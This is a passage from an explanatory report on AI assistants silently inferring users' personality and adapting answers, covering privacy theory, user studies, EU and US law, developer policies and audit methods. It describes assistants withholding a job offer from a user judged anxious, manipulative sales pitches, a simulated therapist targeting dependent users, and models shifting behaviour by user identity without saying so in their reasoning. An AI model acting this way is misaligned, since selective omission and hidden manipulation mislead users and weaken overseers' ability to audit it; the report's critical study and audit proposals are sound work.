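When the assistant infers neuroticism from a user's messages, the type of information changes. Nissenbaum compares this to moving up a food chain, with "higher-order" data feeding on "lower-order" data. Her best-known example is the retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. She argues that the rules for the original data don't carry over to what is inferred from it, though companies often assume they do. Being allowed to know that a customer buys vitamins doesn't entitle a shop to know that she is pregnant. The shop must follow the rules for who may have information about a pregnancy and on what terms, however it got that information. So even though the job-offer user agreed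 to share some messages, the company would also have to show that a career adviser may appropriately hold a personality assessment of someone who didn't ask for one.

Nissenbaum thinks a flow of information can be acceptable even if it breaks an existing norm. To decide whether it is, she would weigh the interests of the people affected, broader values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purpose of the setting. If patients fear that their medical information will reach the wrong people, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, users who suspect that an assistant is assessing their personality may hide how worried they are and get worse advice.

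Nissenbaum's theory has a gap when the same assistant infers a trait and acts on it, because the information doesn't go to anyone new. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add the use of the information as a sixth feature, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Silent adaptation is a good reason to add it, because a company could use the same estimate of neuroticism to soften a sentence or to pick out customers for a coaching course, and the original five features would be identical in both cases.

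The main objection to contextual integrity (CI) is that it needs settled norms, and new technologies may not have any. Nissenbaum judged web search by the norms of public libraries, where librarians keep readers' searches confidential. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, replies that those norms get their authority from the history and purposes of libraries, so they have no authority on the web. Assistants are an even harder case because the job-offer conversation resembles talking to a friend, a careers adviser, a therapist and a search engine. A friend may form an opinion of the user's character, but few people would want a search engine to do so.

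Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, predicts that this uncertainty would favour companies if courts adopted the theory. A company with experienced lawyers could argue for whichever comparison suited it, and an individual user would struggle to respond. Nissenbaum had already written in 2019 that a comparison with an older practice isn't essential, because an analyst can describe the new flow and directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved. That avoids Prégent's objection but gives judges less guidance, since people disagree about what an assistant is for. The theory seems better at showing what changes when an assistant turns a user's words into a personality estimate than at deciding whether the change is acceptable.

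### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a legal right that would make companies justify their conclusions about people. They argue that European data protection law gives people some control over the data a company collects but little over how the company evaluates them, and so they call inferences "economy class" personal data.

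Their right would cover "high-risk" inferences. These either invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before making such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

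A developer that wanted its assistant to filter job offers by the user's neuroticism would have to defend judging people's personalities from requests for help, and explain why anxious people should see fewer jobs. It would also have to report the accuracy of those judgments, which would be embarrassingly low if it were close to the average correlation of .12 that GPT-4 achieved from conversations with an ordinary assistant.

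German law offers a partial precedent. From 2010, it required companies that predicted people's creditworthiness to use sound statistical methods and relevant data, and barred them from relying on a person's address alone. Those rules are no longer in force.

The proposal would also let people challenge an inference afterwards. This works best when someone can check the facts. If a company wrongly concludes that Jessie doesn't own her home, she can send it the deed. If it predicts that Jade will default on a loan in the next five years, she can only offer more information and argue. An inference about neuroticism is closer to Jade's case. The user could take a questionnaire to dispute it, but the company could reply that its estimate measures how the user behaves under pressure.

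The company also wouldn't have to change its decision, which is probably the main objection to the proposal. Wachter and Mittelstadt say they don't want to take decisions away from private companies. Their right gives people only a chance to persuade the company. They also accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and a company could cite any of these to keep its explanation vague.

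A credit-scoring company can justify its inferences in advance because it has chosen which ones to make, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may never have decided that the assistant should estimate neuroticism. Although the developer could justify a stored label or a deliberate feature, it can't easily justify a reaction to worried phrases if the model learned that reaction from its training data.

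### How 18 ChatGPT users judged inferences about themselves

Philosophical and legal arguments about what people ought to object to don't show what they actually mind. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) describes a study in which 18 regular ChatGPT users judged conclusions drawn from their own chat histories. The researchers adapted the General User Model, which stores observations and inferences separately. Their software extracted facts from each person's history, inferred things the person hadn't stated, and linked every inference to the messages behind it.

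The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. For each category, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the software added the one it rated most sensitive from the rest. This produced 215 inferences in total, 12 for each participant except one, who had 11.

On average, participants rated their comfort with an inference at about 4 out of 5. They reported much more interest than distress, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. Surprise made a large difference:

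| How participants rated the inference | Inferences | Mean comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman was disturbed that the system could infer from her earlier conversations that she might be socially isolated, though she didn't dispute the inference. Telling people in advance what a system can infer might therefore reduce their discomfort, but the researchers didn't test this. People who are no longer surprised by an inference also haven't necessarily consented to it.

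Mistakes also bothered people. Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, and only 15 of those (9%) made them uncomfortable, compared with at least 22 of the other 49. Some mistakes came from text that wasn't about the participant. One person had pasted in a job description, and the system assumed a detail from it was true of them. Another had brainstormed ideas for a course, and the system inferred that they were interested in acting.

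Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI platform used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to show relevant ads, and 2.34 if third-party tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns gave an average of 3.56 for the platform, which they saw as a company they had chosen to deal with, unlike the advertisers and third-party tools.

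Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to advertisers or to advertising. "Improving future conversations" is also an attractive way to describe personalization. The researchers didn't ask how participants would feel if the platform used an inference to leave out a job offer or sell them its own coaching course. One participant found recommendations less intrusive than an assistant "changing how it talks to you", which they called creepy. This is only one remark, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone considers a change of tone harmless.

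The sample was small, fairly young and unusually familiar with AI. Participants rated their familiarity at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and 15 of the 18 used language models every day. They also had to be willing to load their chat histories into a research tool, which probably kept out the people who worry most about privacy. Comfort in the general population could well be lower. Even among similar users, a result of 14 out of 18 could reflect a true share of about half to over 90%.

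The inferences came from the researchers' software, so they don't show what ChatGPT itself infers about anyone. Since participants saw every inference before judging it, their ratings measure comfort with disclosed inferences. People might feel differently if they learned that an assistant had been acting on the same inferences for months without telling them.

### Can users foresee what an assistant will infer?

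Sending a message might count as accepting an assistant's inferences if users could predict them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether 240 American adults could do so. Each read four short texts that revealed something about the writer, such as age, income or relationship status, without stating it. Participants guessed which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each text, and did only a little better than chance. Nearly half were concerned once they learned the answer.

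The researchers then asked participants to rewrite each text so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. People mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Someone who changes "I've just retired from the school" to "I recently stopped teaching" has reworded the clue without removing it. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT was more successful than the participants, so software could help people hide what they don't want to reveal.

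The study used artificial texts that resembled online comments, and people may be better at judging their own messages. It also covered demographic facts, not personality. Users may find inferences about personality harder to foresee, because the cues can be spread across their writing style rather than contained in one revealing detail. Assistants also make more mistakes about personality than about demographic facts, and a calm person has no reason to expect an assistant to note that they are anxious.

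Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies can't fix consent on the internet, because people can't understand all the relevant facts when they agree. People often consent to surgery without fully understanding it too, but professional rules limit what a surgeon may do with that consent. Nissenbaum wants similar limits on what websites may collect and share, whatever their users have accepted.

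### Five ways of telling the user

A company can tell users about inferred traits in several ways, which give them different kinds of control. The table shows how each might look to the user with two job offers.

| Form of disclosure | What the user might see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | "We may use your conversations to personalize responses" | Decide whether to use the service |
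| Notice at the moment of use | "I've covered only the insurance job because you seem worried about risk" | Ask for the other half before Friday |
| Inspectable profile | "Anxious about career decisions", with links to three messages | Correct or delete the entry |
| Answer when asked | A reply to "Did you leave anything out because of what you think I'm like?" | Follow up a suspicion |
| Opt-in | "Adapt to my personality", switched off until the user turns it on | Refuse in advance |

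A general policy may be most useful to journalists, researchers and regulators, who can compare it with what the company does. Users rarely read these policies, and Diamantis partly blames companies for making them hard to understand. Even a careful reader learns only that the assistant personalizes its answers, not which answers it changed. Participants who knew about the sensors in the heart-rate experiment had the same problem.

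A notice at the moment of use avoids this because it concerns a particular answer. The user can object while it still matters, as when ChatGPT explains that it chose a restaurant to avoid cramped seating. But people stop reading notices when there are too many. If an assistant showed 20 a day and only one a week mattered to a real decision, the user would have to read about 140 to catch that one, and most people would soon dismiss them all by reflex. Monteiro and colleagues cite research on device permissions to warn that approving every action by a third-party tool could become too great a burden. Their participants wanted to give such approvals, but the study was too short to show whether they would keep reading the requests.

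Notices can also make an anxious person more anxious. A developer can set a notice to appear when software uses a stored label or a filtering rule, but if a neural network shifts to a gentler tone without either, nothing will trigger the notice.

Users can check an inspectable profile whenever they want. Its links to the original messages matter because they let users see why the system made a mistake. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to be able to tell the chatbot, "I only asked you one time." The researchers recommend letting users correct an inference, restrict who can use it, or have it expire.

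But a profile usually shows what the assistant concluded, not what it did as a result. The experimental dashboard that let users change an estimate and rerun the answer is a partial exception. A profile may also be incomplete, and users may approve wrong entries because people easily accept vague descriptions of themselves. Reading a profile can also be painful. One participant read an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and intensive coursework, which brought back memories of that time.

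Letting users ask the assistant directly doesn't interrupt anyone, but users have to suspect something before they ask, and the assistant's reply may be inaccurate. A language model generates an account of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so the account may not match the process that produced the earlier answer. If the system added a stored note to the conversation, the assistant can report that note, but reporting whether the note changed the answer is much harder.

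Inaccurate explanations can still be convincing. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month and then saw it identify, imitate and explain their values. Thirteen finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but the bot's predictions of participants' answers to a values questionnaire were only moderately accurate. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The explanations were only part of what participants saw, so something else may have convinced them. Still, Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on such explanations. A user who asks whether an assistant has treated them fairly is likely to want to believe a friendly answer.

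Susan Schneider prefers explicit opt-in, which lets users refuse before the assistant has inferred anything about them. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls, so most users will probably keep whatever default the company chooses.

Opt-in is weak because people choose before they know what the assistant will infer. With a single switch, someone who wants a gentler tone may not realize that they have also agreed to let the assistant filter their job offers. Separate switches would help. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were less comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships (3.11 out of 5) than about their interests (4.17). But opinions varied so much within each category that blocking a whole category would also block inferences people welcome. A long page of switches would also bring back fatigue.

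Consent can also be a sign of resignation. One participant said they had "consented and signed away that violation" because help with writing emails was worth it to them.

Turning off personality inference doesn't prevent every inference, because the model still has to process a message that sounds worried. An honest label for the setting would specify whether turning it off stops the assistant from storing a personality profile, using one to choose recommendations, or both.

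## What laws and developers' own rules require

Several broader laws in the EU and the United States cover parts of what assistants do when they silently guess their users' personalities, though neither has a law specifically about the practice. Data protection law applies because a guess about a person is information about that person. The EU's AI Act restricts some ways of making and using these guesses, and consumer law limits how companies may use them to sell things. For the job-offer user, the rules that apply depend largely on where they live and whether they type or speak.

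### Personality guesses as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this can include opinions and assessments, in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. By the same reasoning, a note that a user is "high in neuroticism" is that user's personal data if the assistant stores it under their account, whether or not it is true.

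Automatically estimating someone's neuroticism is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. Profiling is legal if the company has a legal basis for it, such as the user's consent. The company could instead argue that it can't provide the service without the profile, but the EU's Court of Justice made that hard to argue in a 2023 case involving Meta, and an assistant can compare two jobs without a personality score. The company could also rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's interests.

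Users have several rights over such a profile:

- They can ask for a copy, as the people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues did.
- They can have inaccurate data corrected, though it is hard to prove that a personality estimate is wrong.
- If the company relies on legitimate interests, they can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.
- If the company uses the profile for direct marketing, it must stop when they object, whatever its reasons.

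These rights are of little use against a guess the assistant never saved, because there is nothing to send when the user asks for a copy.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities in 2018 give the denial of a job as an example. Leaving the start-up out of an answer probably doesn't qualify, because the user still has the offer. According to the guidelines, targeted advertising usually doesn't qualify either, but it can if the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities, for example by repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

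These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly by narrowing its definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the narrower definition when they agreed on their position in October 2026. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could begin, so the existing GDPR continues to apply.

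### When a guess counts as health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent to process these, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Personality isn't on the list, but a guess about someone's personality can come close to a guess about their mental health.

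The Court of Justice has extended this protection to facts that can only be inferred. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required some people to declare their private interests, which officials published online, it held that a partner's name counts as special-category data because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect and the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that an online order for non-prescription medicine is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

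Together, these rulings suggest that "probably has an anxiety disorder" is health data even if an assistant wrongly guessed it from three worried messages. "High in neuroticism" is less clear because it describes a common, ordinary trait. But people high in neuroticism are more likely to develop anxiety and depression, so a regulator could argue that a high score reveals something about mental health.

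The strict rule for health data seems more workable if it applies only when the assistant draws a conclusion about the user's health and stores or uses it. Most long chat histories contain remarks like "I can't sleep", and if every such remark were health data, a developer would need explicit consent to handle ordinary conversations.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only when a system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Article 5 bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

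The Commission has published guidelines on these bans, which are non-binding according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors" (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2025). The coaching pitch in (d) fits this description well. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model like the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which learned to target dependent users although no one intended it to. The ban applies to harmful effects as well as deliberate aims, but the law firm Freshfields notes that incidental manipulation may fall outside it.

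The significant-harm requirement probably excludes most everyday sales pitches. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the harm can be psychological or financial, and that its scale, its cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected matter. Selling one user a €300 course they didn't need is unlikely to count as significant harm, but aiming the same pitch at every anxious user for a year might.

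A second ban concerns exploiting people's vulnerabilities. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted it to cover people's "known or predicted personality traits". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticized the amendments for mentioning personality traits six times without defining them. The final ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so an assistant that exploits an anxious user doesn't break it unless the anxiety is severe enough to count as a disability or the user is vulnerable in one of the other ways.

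The ban on social scoring kept its reference to personality. It applies when a company evaluates people over a period of time, using their behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate, or unrelated to the setting the data came from. A profile built over months of chats could count as an evaluation over time, though a guess from one conversation does not. If a company used that profile to charge anxious people more for insurance, the ban might apply.

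### Why the AI Act treats voice and text differently

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and include faces and voices. They also include the rhythm of someone's typing, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), but not the meaning of the words they type. The same conclusion about the job-offer user can therefore fall under different rules:

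| What the assistant uses | What it concludes | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The typed words "I can't sleep" | The user is afraid | Not emotion recognition |
| Fast, uneven typing | The user is afraid | Emotion recognition |
| A shaky voice | The user is afraid | Emotion recognition |
| A slow, hoarse voice | The user is tired | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
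| A shaky voice | The user is high in neuroticism | Possibly biometric categorisation |

The last row is my reading of the definitions, because no official example covers personality. A trait isn't an emotion, but the Act has a separate category for systems that use biometric data to assign people to groups. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that guesses customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalize advertising. A system that sorted customers into anxious and calm groups by voice would work in much the same way.

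The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers hiring and university admissions, and that the medical exception doesn't extend to general monitoring of stress or burnout. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, so it stops an employer from using software to detect anger in its call-centre workers' voices but not in their emails.

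Elsewhere, a company can use emotion recognition but must tell people about it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It also applies to biometric categorisation. The company must tell people by the time they are first exposed to the system, for example in a pop-up before a computer game that films the player's face.

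According to European Commission guidelines (2026), the notice that the AI Act requires for emotion recognition doesn't have to explain why a company is using the system, though data protection law may require an explanation. A company whose voice assistant recommends different things to people who sound afraid could comply by stating only "This service recognizes emotions." Under the guidelines, informing people doesn't make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

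It is also unclear whether the duty covers a general-purpose assistant that happens to react to a shaky voice, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. Under the draft guidelines, companion chatbots might count if their developers intend them to recognize emotions on voice or video calls. The guidelines treat inferring anger from a raised voice as emotion recognition, but not simply noticing that the voice is raised. A developer can separate these two steps in a classifier with an "angry" label, but when a model processes sound directly and replies more gently, it may be impossible to tell which of the two happened.

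Emotion recognition systems outside work and education also count as "high-risk", a category with further duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendment kept the existing bans and the duty to inform people.

One reason to treat voices and faces more strictly than text is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control a tremor in their voice. Another is the weak scientific basis for reading emotions from bodies, which the AI Act's preamble cites. But typed conversations can also reveal a great deal, and the Act's rules on emotion recognition wouldn't apply even to a text chatbot instructed to assess its users' personalities covertly. The GDPR fills some of this gap because its protection of health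 data depends on what a company concludes, whether from a voice or from typed words.

The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification, so a measurement of vocal pitch may not qualify. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the results as ordinary personal data but still found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles.

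### California, state biometric laws and the FTC

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The closest equivalent is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers larger businesses. Unusually, its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions" and other attributes. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks, even if it generated them itself from public information, but need not reveal an algorithm that is a trade secret.

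A Californian can also have an inaccurate inference corrected. The right to delete is weaker, because it covers information that the business collected *from* the consumer, which may not include its inferences. The law also doesn't generally require consent before a company makes an inference, so the user has to know enough to ask about it. From January 2027, further rules will require businesses to give people notice and some ability to opt out when automated systems make significant decisions such as hiring. Those rules are unlikely to help the job-offer user, because advice about which job to take isn't a hiring decision.

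State biometric laws are strict but mostly concern identification. Illinois requires a company to get written permission before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more if it doesn't. It's doubtful that the law covers analysing tone of voice. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in Meta's favour because the face data at issue couldn't identify anyone. An assistant probably needs permission in Illinois to recognize its owner's voice, but may not need it just to notice a tremor.

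Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company infers from other data, including through machine learning, and lets consumers sue. Like the GDPR, it could cover an AI assistant's guess that a user has an anxiety disorder, even if the user wrote only about a job.

New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer those users to crisis services, and California has a similar law. Both laws concern signs of immediate danger and don't require operators to keep a lasting profile of the user.

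Across the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and leaving out important information can be enough. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In a 2023 blog post about chatbots, FTC staff warned companies against steering people into harmful decisions about things like money and jobs, and said that people should know when an answer directs them to a product because of a commercial relationship.

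The FTC can also hold a company to its own promises, which gives developers' voluntary rules some legal force. If a developer states that advertising doesn't influence its assistant's answers when it does, that statement may be deceptive.

### What developers have promised about influence

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, prohibits ChatGPT from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. It also treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Leaving out the start-up would seem to break that rule, even if the assistant meant well.

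Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from using persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases and from creating false impressions through selective emphasis. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable telling the user about, or that the user would be upset to discover, as a warning sign of manipulation.

The constitution also warns Claude against making unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive information. The same rule could easily be written for personality, where the evidence is usually weaker.

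Google and Meta have published much less about how their assistants may influence users. Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app mostly cover harmful content, such as instructions for dangerous activities.

OpenAI's usage policies contain a stricter rule on profiling, but it applies to people and businesses that use its models. They may not use the models to classify individuals by personal traits or infer sensitive attributes about them, and they may not infer emotions at work or in education without a medical or safety reason. The policies don't address whether ChatGPT itself may profile its users in similar ways.

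### Memory, sensitive data and advertising

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it was steering the system away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. In the donated histories, ChatGPT had saved that one user felt lonely at times. This may not have broken the policy, since loneliness isn't a health condition, but many people would consider it just as private.

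Google made a similar commitment in January 2026, when it let Gemini draw on users' email, photos and searches. It said it aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters like health. Google also acknowledged that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and wrongly conclude that the user loves golf, when they were there only because they love their son. Google's solution was for users to correct Gemini, but they can do this only if the mistake shows up in an answer.

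The four companies differ most on advertising:

| Company | Published position on conversations and advertising |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It may choose them using the current conversation and past chats, but doesn't give advertisers the chats. |
| Anthropic | Announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising |
| Google | Stated in its privacy information for Gemini that it wasn't using chats there to show advertisements, and that it would tell users if this changed |
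| Meta | Has used conversations with Meta AI to personalize content and advertisements since December 2025, initially outside the EU, the UK and South Korea |

Meta uses people's chats with its AI to choose advertisements, but it excludes religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories, so it doesn't include personality either. Meta could follow its rule and still show someone an advertisement because their messages suggested that they were impulsive or easily worried. Meta gives the harmless example of a person who chats about hiking and might then see advertisements for boots.

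OpenAI promised that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. A conversation about two job offers isn't obviously sensitive, so a labelled advertisement for career coaching could appear beneath it. Users can recognize this as advertising more easily than a pitch inside the answer, but it can still appeal to their anxiety while leaving the answer unchanged. EU Law Analysis argues that a chatbot's access to past conversations and its users' trust make lasting manipulation easier.

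Anthropic explained its decision with an example similar to the job-offer case, in which someone tells an assistant that they are having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising can explore the causes, while a company that depends on advertising has a reason to have its assistant look for a sale. The argument is sensible, but it also suits Anthropic, which earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, and Anthropic left itself room to change the policy. A subscription company can also benefit from making anxious users dependent on its assistant.

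These policies cover what an assistant remembers, which advertisements it shows and whether it manipulates people. An assistant can silently estimate a user's personality and adjust its answers to fit without clearly breaking any of these rules. None of the policies specifies whether it may do so, how accurate the estimate would have to be, or when the assistant would have to mention it.

### The two job offers under these rules

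If the user types, softening the tone, as in (a), is legal in both the EU and the United States. The developer should disclose in its privacy policy that it personalizes answers, but doesn't have to tell users each time the assistant softens its tone. Giving only the encouraging figure in (b) is probably legal too, as long as the overall impression is accurate. The developers' rules are a little stricter. An assistant that chose the figure to make the start-up look safer than it is would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules.

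The law offers limited protection against (c). No general rule requires an assistant to give a complete answer. Missing out on a job that pays a third more could count as significant harm under the AI Act, but the user would have to show that the omission was manipulative or deceptive and that they would otherwise have taken the job. A GDPR request might turn up a stored note such as "anxious, dislikes risk". If the assistant never saved one, the user would have only the incomplete answer as evidence.

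If the coaching company in (d) paid for the recommendation, hiding that from the user would probably break consumer law in both places. An EU user could also object to profiling for marketing, and the company would have to stop. But showing someone a true, clearly labeled pitch because they seem anxious may well be legal. It could still break Anthropic's rule against exploiting psychological weaknesses, which applies whether or not anyone is paid.

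If the user phones instead, most of this stays the same, but in the EU the company may also have to tell them that it uses emotion recognition. This duty applies if the assistant processes the sound directly and its developer intended it to respond to emotion. If the assistant first turns the speech into text and discards the sound, it can infer the user's mood only from the words, so the same rules apply as for a typed message.

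The difference would be greater if the insurance company used an AI system to interview the user for a job. Software that used the user's voice to judge how nervous they were would be illegal in the EU, because the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace covers hiring. The ban wouldn't apply if the software made the same judgment from typed answers, but from December 2027 the company would have to follow the Act's high-risk rules for recruitment software.

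## How to audit an assistant for silent adaptation

A user who asks about two job offers and gets advice on only one can't tell from that answer why the other is missing. The assistant may have guessed that they were anxious, or it may leave out an offer in one answer out of five no matter who is asking. An auditor has four ways to investigate, and each can miss something:

- A paired test compares answers to two conversations that differ only in one cue about the user. It can show that the cue changes the answer, but not what the assistant concluded from it.
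- Stored records show what the assistant has saved about someone. They don't include guesses it never saved, or show whether it used the ones it did.
- The model's written reasoning can reveal a guess in plain words, but only if the model wrote it down.
- Internal activity can reveal a guess that appears nowhere else, but current methods of reading it make many mistakes.

### A paired test with 280 identities

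*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), published by the research organization Transluce, tested whether Claude treats people differently depending on who they are. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which at the time added a logged-in user's email address to the text the model receives. They kept the questions the same and swapped in the email address, folder name and a short memory file of 280 different people.

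The identities came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organizations, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the American public. The invented colleagues help show whether Claude is reacting to the name or the employer. If it treats a famous researcher differently but not an unknown person at the same company, it is reacting to the name.

Claude answered about 100 questions for each identity on each of four tasks. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chances of solving very hard exam questions, graded another answer, and responded to requests that sounded harmful but might be innocent. None of its answers should depend much on who is asking.

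The average differences were small. With famous people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident in predictions about itself than with the general public, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the hard questions. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. No user would notice these differences, but the shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. It treated borderline requests from the linguist Emily Bender with suspicion 14 points more often than usual. Claude was reacting to names in its training data, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment.

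Models can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor also needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Zhong and colleagues estimated that, over 100 borderline requests, chance alone gives an ordinary user's suspicion rate a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Askell received 3.3 points less suspicion with an email address the researchers had constructed for her, and 11 points less with one she had published. Chance could easily explain the smaller difference, but it is hard to see how it would explain the larger one.

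The four tasks aren't a fair sample of what people ask, because the researchers first ran a small pilot and expanded only the tasks that showed an effect. The tasks they dropped mostly had clear right answers. Job advice doesn't, so it seems closer to the tasks they kept.

When tested with Askell's identity, 22 of 24 models from six families became less confident about their own behaviour, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. But among all 280 identities tested on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, hers had only the 45th-largest effect. An invented person with an address at a real AI safety organization had the second-largest. An auditor who tests only the cue that had the largest effect in one model could therefore miss a large effect in another.

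The study varied users' identity, not their personality. It shows that information about a user can change answers to unrelated questions, and it is a good template for measuring this. Auditors would need a separate test to find out whether a few worried messages have a similar effect.

### What stored records leave out

Records are the easiest evidence to understand. Users can look through an assistant's memory or use their legal right to a copy of their data, and a company's own auditors can read everything the model received, including hidden instructions. If auditors found "anxious, dislikes risk" in that text, they would have good reason to examine the answers the assistant gave that user more closely.

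An assistant can have a record about a user without using it. The memory file in the Claude Code experiment linked to a second file about the user, which Claude never opened. An assistant can also draw on information that isn't in its records. When the researchers gave Claude only a name and a professional background, it recalled specific achievements of 61% to 71% of the famous users, none of which were in the file. A model can't recall an ordinary user's achievements this way, but it can guess that they are anxious each time they write, without saving anything.

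Deleting a record and asking the same question again is a better test than reading the record. A user can try a rough version by repeating a question in a chat with memory turned off. One pair of answers proves little, though, because answers to the same question usually differ anyway.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can search it for remarks like "this user seems anxious". In the main Claude experiment, Zhong and colleagues had another model check 14,066 responses for reasoning that mentioned who the user was, and it found such reasoning in only 118 of them (0.8%).

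Older models mentioned the user in their reasoning much more often than some recent ones. With Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 did so 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 30% of the time, compared with less than 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, whose behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, mentioned the user 63% of the time. Companies also often release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a mention of the user.

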